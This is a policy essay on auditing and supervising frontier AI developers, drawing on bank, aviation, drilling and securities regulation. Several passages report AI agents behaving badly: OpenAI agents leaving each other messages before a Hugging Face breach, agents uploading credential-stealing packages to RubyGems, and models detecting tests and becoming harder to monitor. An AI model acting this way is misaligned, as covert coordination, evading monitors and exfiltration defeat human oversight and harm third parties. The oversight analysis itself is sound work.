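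Most of the Gujarat reforms would be cheap to copy for so few companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. The government could have a second team repeat the audits of all six signatories for perhaps $6 million a year. That is small compared with the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested as the threshold for covering a company. A levy on the developers could fund a central pool that pays both teams. Assigning auditors at random would be harder until there are enough qualified ones.

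### Judging without an agreed standard

A second audit team would be less useful for AI than it was in Gujarat, because there is often no measurement to repeat. The legal limit for particulate matter there was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air. If an auditor reported 140 and the re-check found 200, everyone knew what was in dispute and that only the first reading was within the limit. If two AI auditors disagree about how likely a model is to evade its monitoring, no instrument can show who is closer to the truth.

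According to Brundage and colleagues, no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or detailed enough. The Institute for Security and Technology says there is no agreed way to measure the risks of loss of control or of AI that speeds up its own development. Under OpenAI's proposed framework, CAISI would develop the missing methods with the companies. The institute accepts that officials need the companies' expertise, but warns that a neutral law would in effect become the industry's if it relied on the industry's own measures.

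A compliance audit like the one in Illinois avoids most of this problem because it checks a company against its own plan. Where auditors have to judge adequacy, detailed criteria would help, but companies may work on whatever the auditors measure and neglect the rest. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own tests and keep them secret from the company, while publishing the general goals. They also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would be a good early test of whether a proposed standard is ready for use in law.

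### Four levels of assurance

People who hear that a company passed an audit may not know whether the auditor spent three weeks on one product or three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The dates and costs in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor does | Time and cost | What it could detect | What it could miss | Feasible when? |
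|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests versions of one system from outside; reads some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gets partial access to the workings of key systems; repeats some company tests; samples logs; interviews staff | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
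| AAL-3, high | Has full access to all models; monitors continuously; may examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

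The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments that would have had to begin soon after January. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, auditors largely assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. That assumption may be reasonable for routine checks, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

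An AAL-3 audit looks a lot like supervision. The auditor stays for years, may question anyone relevant and follows major decisions as the company makes them. The main difference is that an auditor can't order the company to do anything. If narrow rules need audits this deep, they lose much of their advantage of being cheaper and less intrusive than supervision, though they still limit what officials can order companies to do.

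### Looking in the right place

An auditor can be right about the system they examine and still give a misleading impression of the company. A developer may guard its main product well while its staff use an internal model with fewer restrictions. Or it may secure its public service but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues call these *abstraction errors* and argue that auditors should assess the company as a whole.

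The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal, so an honest AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 could have found nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor would have had a better chance, because interviews and incident records might have led to the team that saw the warning signs in May. But the auditor would also have had to recognise the importance of those signs, which OpenAI's own security leaders failed to do.

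There is some direct evidence that better access helps. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that outsiders with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps in its coverage, which the company then acted on.

Even a thorough audit can soon be out of date. A company may give a model a new tool or relax a filter, and Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. Automated checks could monitor the fastest-changing settings, while people review slower-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

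### What an audit can establish

Audits are most reliable for specific facts that someone else could recheck. An auditor with good access can confirm that a company ran a test as described, followed its own release procedure, stored its weights on systems that meet a stated standard, or sold the same model it had tested. These findings are useful, and companies that expect such checks have less reason to cut corners.

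A finding that a model is safe is much weaker evidence. When an auditor tests a model for three weeks and finds no sign that it can help with new kinds of cyberattack, the reliability of that result depends on how hard the auditor looked and whether the model behaved normally during the tests.

Rare events are even harder for auditors to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete a billion runs in a year, and 19 of them involve serious misconduct that the company hasn't noticed. An auditor who reads a random sample of one million runs has a 0.1% chance of seeing any particular incident, and only about a 2% chance of seeing at least one of the 19. A good auditor would search for suspicious runs instead, perhaps using AI to read all the logs, but that requires complete logs and a fairly good idea of what misconduct looks like.

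A legislature that wants to rely on audits should therefore write duties that two competent auditors would judge the same way. They could agree on whether a company had kept complete records of what its agents do, but not yet on whether it had kept the risk from those agents acceptably low. Keeping records doesn't make the agents safe, but it would leave evidence for anyone who later needs to investigate.

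## What would a supervisor of AI developers do, and what would it cost?

A supervisor would read many of the same records as an auditor, but while the work is still going on, and could also request more records and intervene. Wills proposes that officials learn how the companies work and watch for early signs of trouble, while the government holds off on rigid rules. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If a serious risk appeared later, they would already have the knowledge and the legal power to act.

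*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* sets three conditions for giving officials this much discretion: there is no adequate alternative, the objective matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision can achieve that objective. Wills argues that frontier AI meets all three. The third is the hardest to establish in advance, because it depends on what supervisors can see and how well they use it.

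### How officials supervise a large bank

A large American bank sends its supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its business lines, risks and internal controls. Supervisors spend most of their time reading them. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

The team also meets regularly with people at the bank, from board members to specialists in one line of business. Supervisors can ask open questions, such as how a manager became comfortable with a decision. The answers may reveal a weakness that no standard form covers.

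From time to time the team examines one subject in depth, following a plan it draws up each year. Supervisors mostly check whether the bank manages its risks well. They look at the underlying data when the question is especially important or when they doubt what the bank has told them. They may also examine the same subject at several banks at once. This became more common after the 2008 financial crisis, because supervisors who studied each bank separately had neglected how trouble at one could spread to others.

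Supervisors then tell the bank, usually in private, what they want it to change. Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that most of these communications are not legally binding, although banks usually comply. Banks have good reason to comply because the agencies can escalate. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies the power to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and to remove its officials, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. Banks also need the agencies' approval for mergers and new branches, which gives supervisors leverage over a bank that wants to grow.

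Supervisors had far fewer options in the nineteenth century. The federal official in charge of national banks could close one that broke the law, but closing a bank over a modest breach would have deprived local businesses of credit, so he let violations pass. This is a good argument for giving AI supervisors mild powers as well as drastic ones.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have offices at nuclear power plants, where they can watch the equipment and the people who run it. Their presence makes sense because much of the danger is physical, and an official elsewhere can't see a worn valve. One US banking regulator keeps staff at the largest banks, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

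### The same steps at an AI developer

Supervising AI developers would be more like supervising banks than power plants in how much work must be done on site, because most of what a supervisor would want to see is digital. The main exception is an examination that needs full access to a model's weights. Supervisors should do that at the company to avoid creating a second copy that spies could steal.

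Supervisors would need a legal basis for this. Wills suggests that the legislature forbid companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless they submit to supervision. The threshold could instead be a level of spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. The table shows how the information-gathering steps might work.

| Step | Records and models | Staff to question |
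|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Training runs under way; where unreleased models are in use; test results; incidents and near misses; how much agent activity the company monitors | The safety and security teams |
| Meetings | Plans for the next model; recent surprises; safety concerns that managers decided not to act on | Board members, research leaders, and the engineers who run agents every day |
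| Deep examinations | Agents' logs and written reasoning; versions of a model without its usual refusals; a repeat of any surprising test | The people who ran the tests, including those who disagreed with the conclusion |

As a rough guide, supervisors should be able to see whatever the company's own safety team relies on. If a company argues that a model is safe because monitors read its reasoning, supervisors need samples of the reasoning and the monitors' error rates. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. They would need training data only for particular questions, such as whether somebody had tampered with it. Companies should remove names from customers' conversations before sharing them with supervisors.

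Supervision's largest advantage over checks at release may be access to internal models. Wills points out that supervisors could learn of new capabilities a company has not announced and see how it uses AI in its own work.

Supervisors need remedies that fit the problems they find. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes graduated remedies for a new US agency that would review the security of frontier models. If someone finds a narrow way around a model's restrictions, the company might only have to fix the fault and monitor for further attempts. A model that gives moderate help to people who want to misuse it could go to fewer customers, with better logging. If a model has a highly dangerous capability and people can bypass its safeguards, the agency could restrict it temporarily. An acute threat to national security would lead to an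 emergency order.

This ladder mostly concerns models that customers use or soon will. For internal models, supervisors would need other remedies, such as cutting an agent's access to the internet or pausing its use in research until the company can monitor it properly. These would often cost the company less than a delayed release, so officials could use them earlier and with less fear of being wrong.

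Wills also thinks supervisors could ask a company to hold back a new capability until important institutions have had time to prepare. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, for example, hospitals and utilities might get a few weeks to repair their systems first.

### Does frontier AI justify this much attention?

Few industries have teams of officials who continuously watch individual companies, because this is expensive and intrusive. It seems most worthwhile when fixed checks are easy to game, outsiders struggle to understand the companies, safety can deteriorate quickly, accidents do great damage, and there are few companies to watch. Banking and nuclear power fit this description fairly well. This doesn't prove that their regimes are the right ones, since famous accidents and politics also shaped them.

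*Gaming* is clearly a problem in AI, because developers have a lot to gain from a favourable result and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A company finds it much harder to prepare for an official who may ask for any record than for a known test. But supervisors depend on the company to collect and sort most of what they read, and employees who want to hide something can talk in person instead of writing it down. The right to ask for anything is also of limited use when the company doesn't know the answer, as in most of OpenAI's incidents in 2026.

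Frontier developers are *complex* too, but in a different way from banks. Someone inside a bank usually knows what a given asset is, and a persistent supervisor can find that person. But often nobody knows why a frontier model behaves as it does. Supervisors could still learn what the company knows and notice where it is guessing, but they should not expect to understand the models better than the people who built them.

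The main argument for continuous attention is that problems can develop quickly. About six weeks passed between the first signs that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages and the breach of Hugging Face. A yearly audit would probably have missed that period, and a quarterly report might have too. A supervisor with weekly or monthly meetings would have had a chance to catch the problem in time. But once agents are loose, they can do harm within hours, which is too fast for any schedule of meetings.

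Software could help with the fastest-moving problems. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation, receives automated reports of all transactions in US securities markets and uses algorithms to look for manipulation. An AI supervisor could get a similar feed from developers' own monitoring systems. This works only for data in a standard form, and the software, like a narrow rule, may miss problems nobody thought to look for.

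High stakes can justify a large budget. Suppose a supervisor costs $100 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The supervisor pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm that officials do by mistake, and it assumes that supervision reduces the risk.

Frontier AI meets the last condition best, since only about three to six US companies work at the frontier, compared with 54 American nuclear power plants. The number of companies may grow as capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. If 50 companies could train a dangerous model, giving each its own supervisory team would take up to 1,000 people, and most would need a lighter regime.

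### Supervising without an agreed measure of risk

Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs its losses, with a required minimum. Nuclear supervisors can ask a power company for the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's core will be damaged. Nobody has an accepted number like these for loss of control of an AI system.

Tarullo's account makes banking look a little more like AI development. No one can directly measure a bank's risk of failure, so regulators set limits on substitute measures, mainly the bank's capital and ready cash. American bank supervision also dates back to the early 1800s, long before the detailed rules of recent decades. Without those rules, supervisors effectively decided for themselves how much risk to accept in return for more lending. An industry can therefore have supervisors before it has good measures, and the lack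 of good measures also makes narrow rules harder to write.

But a better version of the objection is that supervisors of AI developers would have no existing decision about acceptable risk to protect, so they would have to make one themselves, largely in private, about risks that concern everybody. Bank supervisors at least have the rules on capital and cash, which express such a decision. Tarullo would have them protect it by looking for practices that subvert it, whether or not the bank intends this. Even so, Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, and Tarullo thinks this makes it difficult to say exactly what they should have done when one fails.

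A legislature could reduce this problem by stating, even roughly, how much risk it will tolerate and by reviewing how supervisors apply that standard. Supervisors could also start with surrogate measures that two people would count the same way. These might include the share of agent activity that a company monitors, the number of employees who can copy the weights, and the time it takes to notice an incident. For Hugging Face, that time was at least eight days. Companies would try to improve the numbers without reducing the danger, but banks can do the same with capital ratios.

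### What Europe's AI Office can do

The European Union has the closest thing to such a regime. Its AI Act covers developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These developers have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026.

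Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers designed to escalate:

- **Information (Article 91).** The office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on its models.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If this information is insufficient, or if the office's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request access to the source code.
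- **Measures (Article 93).** If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. In the most extreme cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it requests access or measures. If the company offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

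Most of the European Commission's approach to AI developers resembles bank supervision. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. It also says it will place more trust in companies that have signed its voluntary Code of Practice and ask more questions of those that haven't, such as Meta.

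The regime still falls short of supervision as Wills describes it. A company doesn't need a licence to train or release a model, so the office has none to revoke. The Act mainly applies to models on the European market and exempts research, so the office's authority over models a company uses only internally is uncertain.

### Has the AI Office used its powers?

So far, the AI Office has used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. By September 1, the office had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk had to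 answer extra questions.

On September 11, a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

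In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was also preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Because of the research exemption, lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly.

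Four months is a short time to judge a regulator. Christoph notes that when the Commission began to enforce its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Still, the formal questions about a July breach came in October. That is closer to an ordinary investigation than to continuous monitoring, although officials may have learned a good deal through informal contacts in the meantime.

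The requests do show why a right to ask questions is valuable alongside a duty to report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Act defines a reportable "serious incident" mainly as death or serious injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the companies or the courts.

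OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library. Some of those packages tried to steal users' credentials. A regulator that could only wait for reports might never have heard about this incident from the company. The AI Office could ask OpenAI how many incidents there had been without first deciding which were "serious".

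The office may find it hard to check the answers. In an open letter, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

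### Uncertainty for companies

The uncertainty that supervision creates for companies can be costly. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month, an unnecessary two-month delay costs its developer $1 billion. The loss to society would probably be smaller, since many customers could use another model in the meantime, but it could still exceed the supervisor's whole budget.

Advance answers from supervisors would reduce this uncertainty, and procedural limits could reduce it further. Rasser would give the government 30 days to review a model before release, mostly while the company runs its own tests. Officials would have to justify any restriction in writing, with independent validation, and the restriction would lapse if they missed a deadline. In an emergency, they could act after a 72-hour review, because they would only be checking one specific claim against results they already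 had.

Supervisors can become only so predictable before they lose their main advantage. Tarullo observes that when agencies try to standardise the work of their bank supervisors, they may discourage the judgement that justifies having supervisors, and banks may face more pointless demands. Deadlines and requirements to give written reasons seem less harmful in this respect than checklists, because they limit how officials act without telling them what to look for.

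### A growing remit

If an agency can ask AI developers about anything, people will ask it to look into privacy, discrimination, copyright, children's safety and much else. These are legitimate concerns, but each would take time from officials who are supposed to prevent catastrophes. Wills proposes defining the supervisor's mandate clearly and leaving other problems to other regulators.

Europe shows how hard this is. The AI Office's first enforcement requests covered copyright as well as cybersecurity and safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This was by design, since the AI Act includes copyright duties. But Christoph reported in May that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, would also give the office sole authority over many AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and over AI systems within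 very large online platforms. Fewer than a third of the office's staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which suggests that such a broad remit spreads people thinly.

A mandate limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control might leave supervisors with no authority over an unexpected kind of danger, although unexpected dangers are the main reason for having supervisors. A legislature could instead define the mandate by the severity of the possible harm rather than its cause. That would keep out most complaints about copyright while still letting supervisors act on unexpected dangers.

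### Secrets in one place

Supervisors would hold a great deal of information that spies and competitors want. Even if they held no model weights, their files might list the unfixed security gaps at every leading developer. A thief could then get that information by breaking into one agency instead of five companies.

Officials can reduce the danger by examining the most sensitive material on the company's premises and by keeping separate notes on each developer. The EU's law helps a little, since the AI Office can evaluate a model through a programming interface without holding a copy. But each precaution makes supervision slower or less complete. A team that keeps separate notes will find it harder to notice that two companies have the same fault. A live feed from developers' monitoring systems also creates a connection that somebody has to defend.

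This risk is real, but it should be weighed against what the companies can already protect. If their own systems couldn't stop a hostile state, a careful supervisor would add only modestly to the total risk, and might reduce it by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. A supervisor would add more risk if developers became much more secure than the government.

### Staff and money

The United States has very little to build on. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, according to Rasser. It has still carried out more than 40 evaluations, and it has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. This resembles the deep examinations that are one part of a bank supervisor's work, except that the companies take part voluntarily and CAISI can't order them to change anything.

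The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that an "equipped" CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, and other proposals would give it $100 million. These figures are seven or eight times its average funding so far, which is perhaps $12 million a year. Neither is an estimate for a full supervisor, but a rough calculation suggests that one need not cost much more. If five developers each had a team of 15 to 20 people, as the largest banks did, the teams would employ 75 to 100. Assuming, for illustration, that each person costs $500,000 a year, including pay, computing and secure offices, 100 people would cost $50 million a year. The agency would need more staff to run tests and manage the teams.

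A budget of $100 million is about 0.03% of what the four biggest investors expected to spend on AI in 2025, so money is a fairly weak objection. The harder problem is finding people who understand frontier models and will work for a government salary. Wills argues that companies can't match the public purpose and authority over important decisions that governments can offer. Rasser proposes paying above the normal civil service scale and borrowing staff from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories.

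The AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety in 2026, fewer than the 75 to 100 in the calculation above. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has also appointed 60 independent experts to its Scientific Panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They can advise on difficult questions and help with evaluations, but part-time advisers are a poor substitute for officials who know one company well.

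People also disagree about who should pay. Banks and power companies commonly pay fees that fund their regulators, which spares taxpayers and lets the budget grow with the industry. Rasser prefers funding from Congress, so that the agency doesn't depend on the companies it oversees. Neither kind of funding stops an agency's leaders from cutting back its work. The Federal Reserve does not rely on Congress for its budget, yet in October 2025 it planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%, according to a report that Tarullo cites.

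Tarullo suspects that AI may eventually offer supervisors the best way to overcome their lack of expertise and time. An AI system could read far more of a developer's logs than a team of 20 people. But the most capable systems come from the few companies being supervised, so supervisors would have to test their own tools carefully and avoid using a developer's model to examine that developer.

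## Why did supervisors fail at Silicon Valley Bank, Boeing, Deepwater Horizon and Madoff?

An agency can have the staff, money and legal powers it needs and still fail. In all four cases, a US agency had authority over the company for years before the disaster, and an official inquiry later examined why the agency had not prevented it.

The cases are not equally good evidence about AI, because only the Federal Reserve, which oversaw Silicon Valley Bank, supervised its company continuously, as Wills proposes for AI developers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an office devoted to Boeing, but that office's main task was to approve designs. The offshore drilling regulator relied on permits and inspections, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looked at Bernard Madoff's firm only occasionally.

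All four inquiries also began after a known disaster, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges this problem in the staff review of its own conduct, which took under seven weeks. Tarullo adds that outsiders seldom see supervisors' work unless a bank fails, so they miss the successes.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 45% across the industry, so its customers had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. At the end of 2022, the bank reported equity of $15 billion, but valuing its bonds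 at market prices would have reduced that to minus $3 billion.

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

The Federal Reserve had plenty of information about SVB and power over it. It could lower the bank's ratings, take enforcement action, and issue formal findings that required the bank to fix a problem.

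| Date | What the supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how SVB managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors in cash |
| Late 2021 | Considered rating SVB's governance deficient, but decided they needed more evidence |
| May 2022 | Issued three serious findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | Took no action when SVB fell short of the cash buffer its own stress test required |
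| August 2022 | Downgraded SVB and planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued their first finding on interest rate risk, after noting weaknesses in three yearly examinations |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| March 10, 2023 | Regulators closed SVB with the enforcement agreement still in draft |

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* blames SVB's managers first, but also concludes that supervisors underestimated the danger and acted too slowly on the problems they found. It says supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus.

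The reviewers also blame a change in policy. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's own decisions reduced the requirements for banks of SVB's size. The threshold for closer supervision rose from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Supervisors told the Federal Reserve reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In 2021, supervisors told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement on its computer systems, but they dropped the plan because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

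The review's criticism of the policy warrants some caution because the policy predated Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who commissioned the review and was by then overseeing supervision. The reviewers also call the policy's effect on SVB difficult to judge. Tarullo notes that the problems at SVB and two other failed banks continued under appointees of both parties.

Jeremy Newell, speaking for a trade group of the largest banks, argued instead in the House Oversight Committee's *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023) that the supervisors had been assertive enough, but about processes and minor risks. His group has an obvious interest in lighter supervision, but SVB's 31 open findings give him some support. Fifteen concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rates. A bank that receives so many demands may also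 struggle to tell which ones its survival depends on.

The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for when to recommend enforcement action. Supervisors could therefore agree that SVB had serious problems without having to act by a particular date.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new MCAS software could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

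The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, and it could have grounded it after the first crash. But before certification, it knew too little about MCAS to see a reason to refuse. US law let the FAA delegate much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but there is no evidence that anyone told the agency. The FAA officials who agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful.

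The delegates were in a difficult position because an employee who delays a company's product on the government's behalf still has to work for that company afterwards. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

The FAA knew much more after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. It had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond to unwanted nose-down movements. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened 132 days after the first.

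Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blame the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They attribute the weak oversight to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors the staff identified. Only one party's staff wrote the report, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

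Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. Boeing could apparently pass the compliance checks with a dangerous design, which is a problem for proposals to replace supervision with such checks, and equally for supervision that leaves most of the work to the company.

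### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. The regulator, the Department of the Interior's Minerals Management Service (MMS), approved drilling plans, issued permits, inspected rigs and enforced safety rules. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue.

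MMS had much less information about offshore drilling than the Federal Reserve had about SVB. Companies were not legally required to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. MMS tried to expand reporting but dropped the plan when the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate. Many injuries probably went unreported.

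MMS had also tried under several administrations to require each company to run a documented safety management system. The industry objected, and the agency adopted the requirement only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. Over the previous twenty years, its budget had stagnated or fallen while deepwater production boomed. *Offshore safety inspections were compromised*, by the environmental advocacy group Oil Change International, cites an analysis that found about one in nine deepwater inspections was unannounced in 2000, but only about one in 80 by 2009.

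MMS did have one good opportunity to intervene days before the explosion, when BP asked to place a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, much deeper than normal. The regulations set a standard procedure but let officials approve a different one if it was at least as safe. An official used this discretion to waive the standard rule in less than 90 minutes, and it is unclear what he did to check the safety of BP's request, according to the passage from the commission's report reprinted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

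Even a careful official would have seen only a small part of the danger. The commission lists nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo, and notes MMS's approval of only this one. The companies made the other eight, some on the rig in the hours before the explosion.

The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It blamed MMS's weakness on a lack of money and technical skill, and on conflicting missions. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission as writing that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, puts more weight on politics, observing that American priorities had gradually shifted from drilling safety towards oil and gas production. If so, a regulator with no revenue to collect might have been nearly as lenient.

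### Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a respected brokerage firm in New York and secretly operated a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. In 2009, the SEC Inspector General, David Kotz, published an investigation of the agency's failure.

According to Kotz, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff from 1992 onwards and carried out three examinations and two investigations. In 2005, the analyst Harry Markopolos sent officials a long list of warning signs and argued that Madoff was probably running the world's largest Ponzi scheme. The SEC could have demanded records from Madoff and from the firms that would have handled his trades. An accurate answer from one of those firms would have exposed him, because he wasn't trading at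 all.

Staff came close to asking for independent evidence of Madoff's trades several times. During an examination that began in 2004, they drafted a letter requesting independent trading data, but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In May 2006, Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the central depository that should have held his clients' shares. He later told Kotz that he expected this to expose him by the following Monday. Nobody followed up with the depository about the account.

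Kotz blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and a narrow focus. The examiners mostly looked for a different offence that they understood better, trading ahead of customers' orders. Two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other's examinations, until Madoff told one of the teams. Kotz found no evidence that bribery or improper influence from senior officials had affected the work.

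The SEC's examinations of Madoff's firm may have made things worse, because he told potential investors about them and some found this reassuring. An AI developer could similarly use a supervisor's silence to reassure people, especially if confidentiality prevented the supervisor from correcting a false impression.

### The causes compared

The table sorts the causes into five types. The ratings are judgements, and a different reader could reasonably change a few of them.

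| Cause | SVB | 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon | Madoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information never obtained | Minor | Major before certification | Major | Major, though easy to obtain |
| Information held but not acted on | Major | Major after the first crash | Some | Major |
| Checks delegated to the firm | Minor | Major | Some | Some: staff relied on Madoff's own records |
| Conflicting missions | Some: pressure to reduce burdens | Some | Major | Little sign of it |
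| Lack of skill | Some | Some | Major | Major |

The most common serious cause was that supervisors did not act on information they had. Lack of skill made this worse, because officials have to recognise a warning before they can act on it. SVB's earlier examiners mostly came from a pool that dealt with smaller banks. The SEC's examiners saw that Madoff's answers were inconsistent but did not realise how much that mattered.

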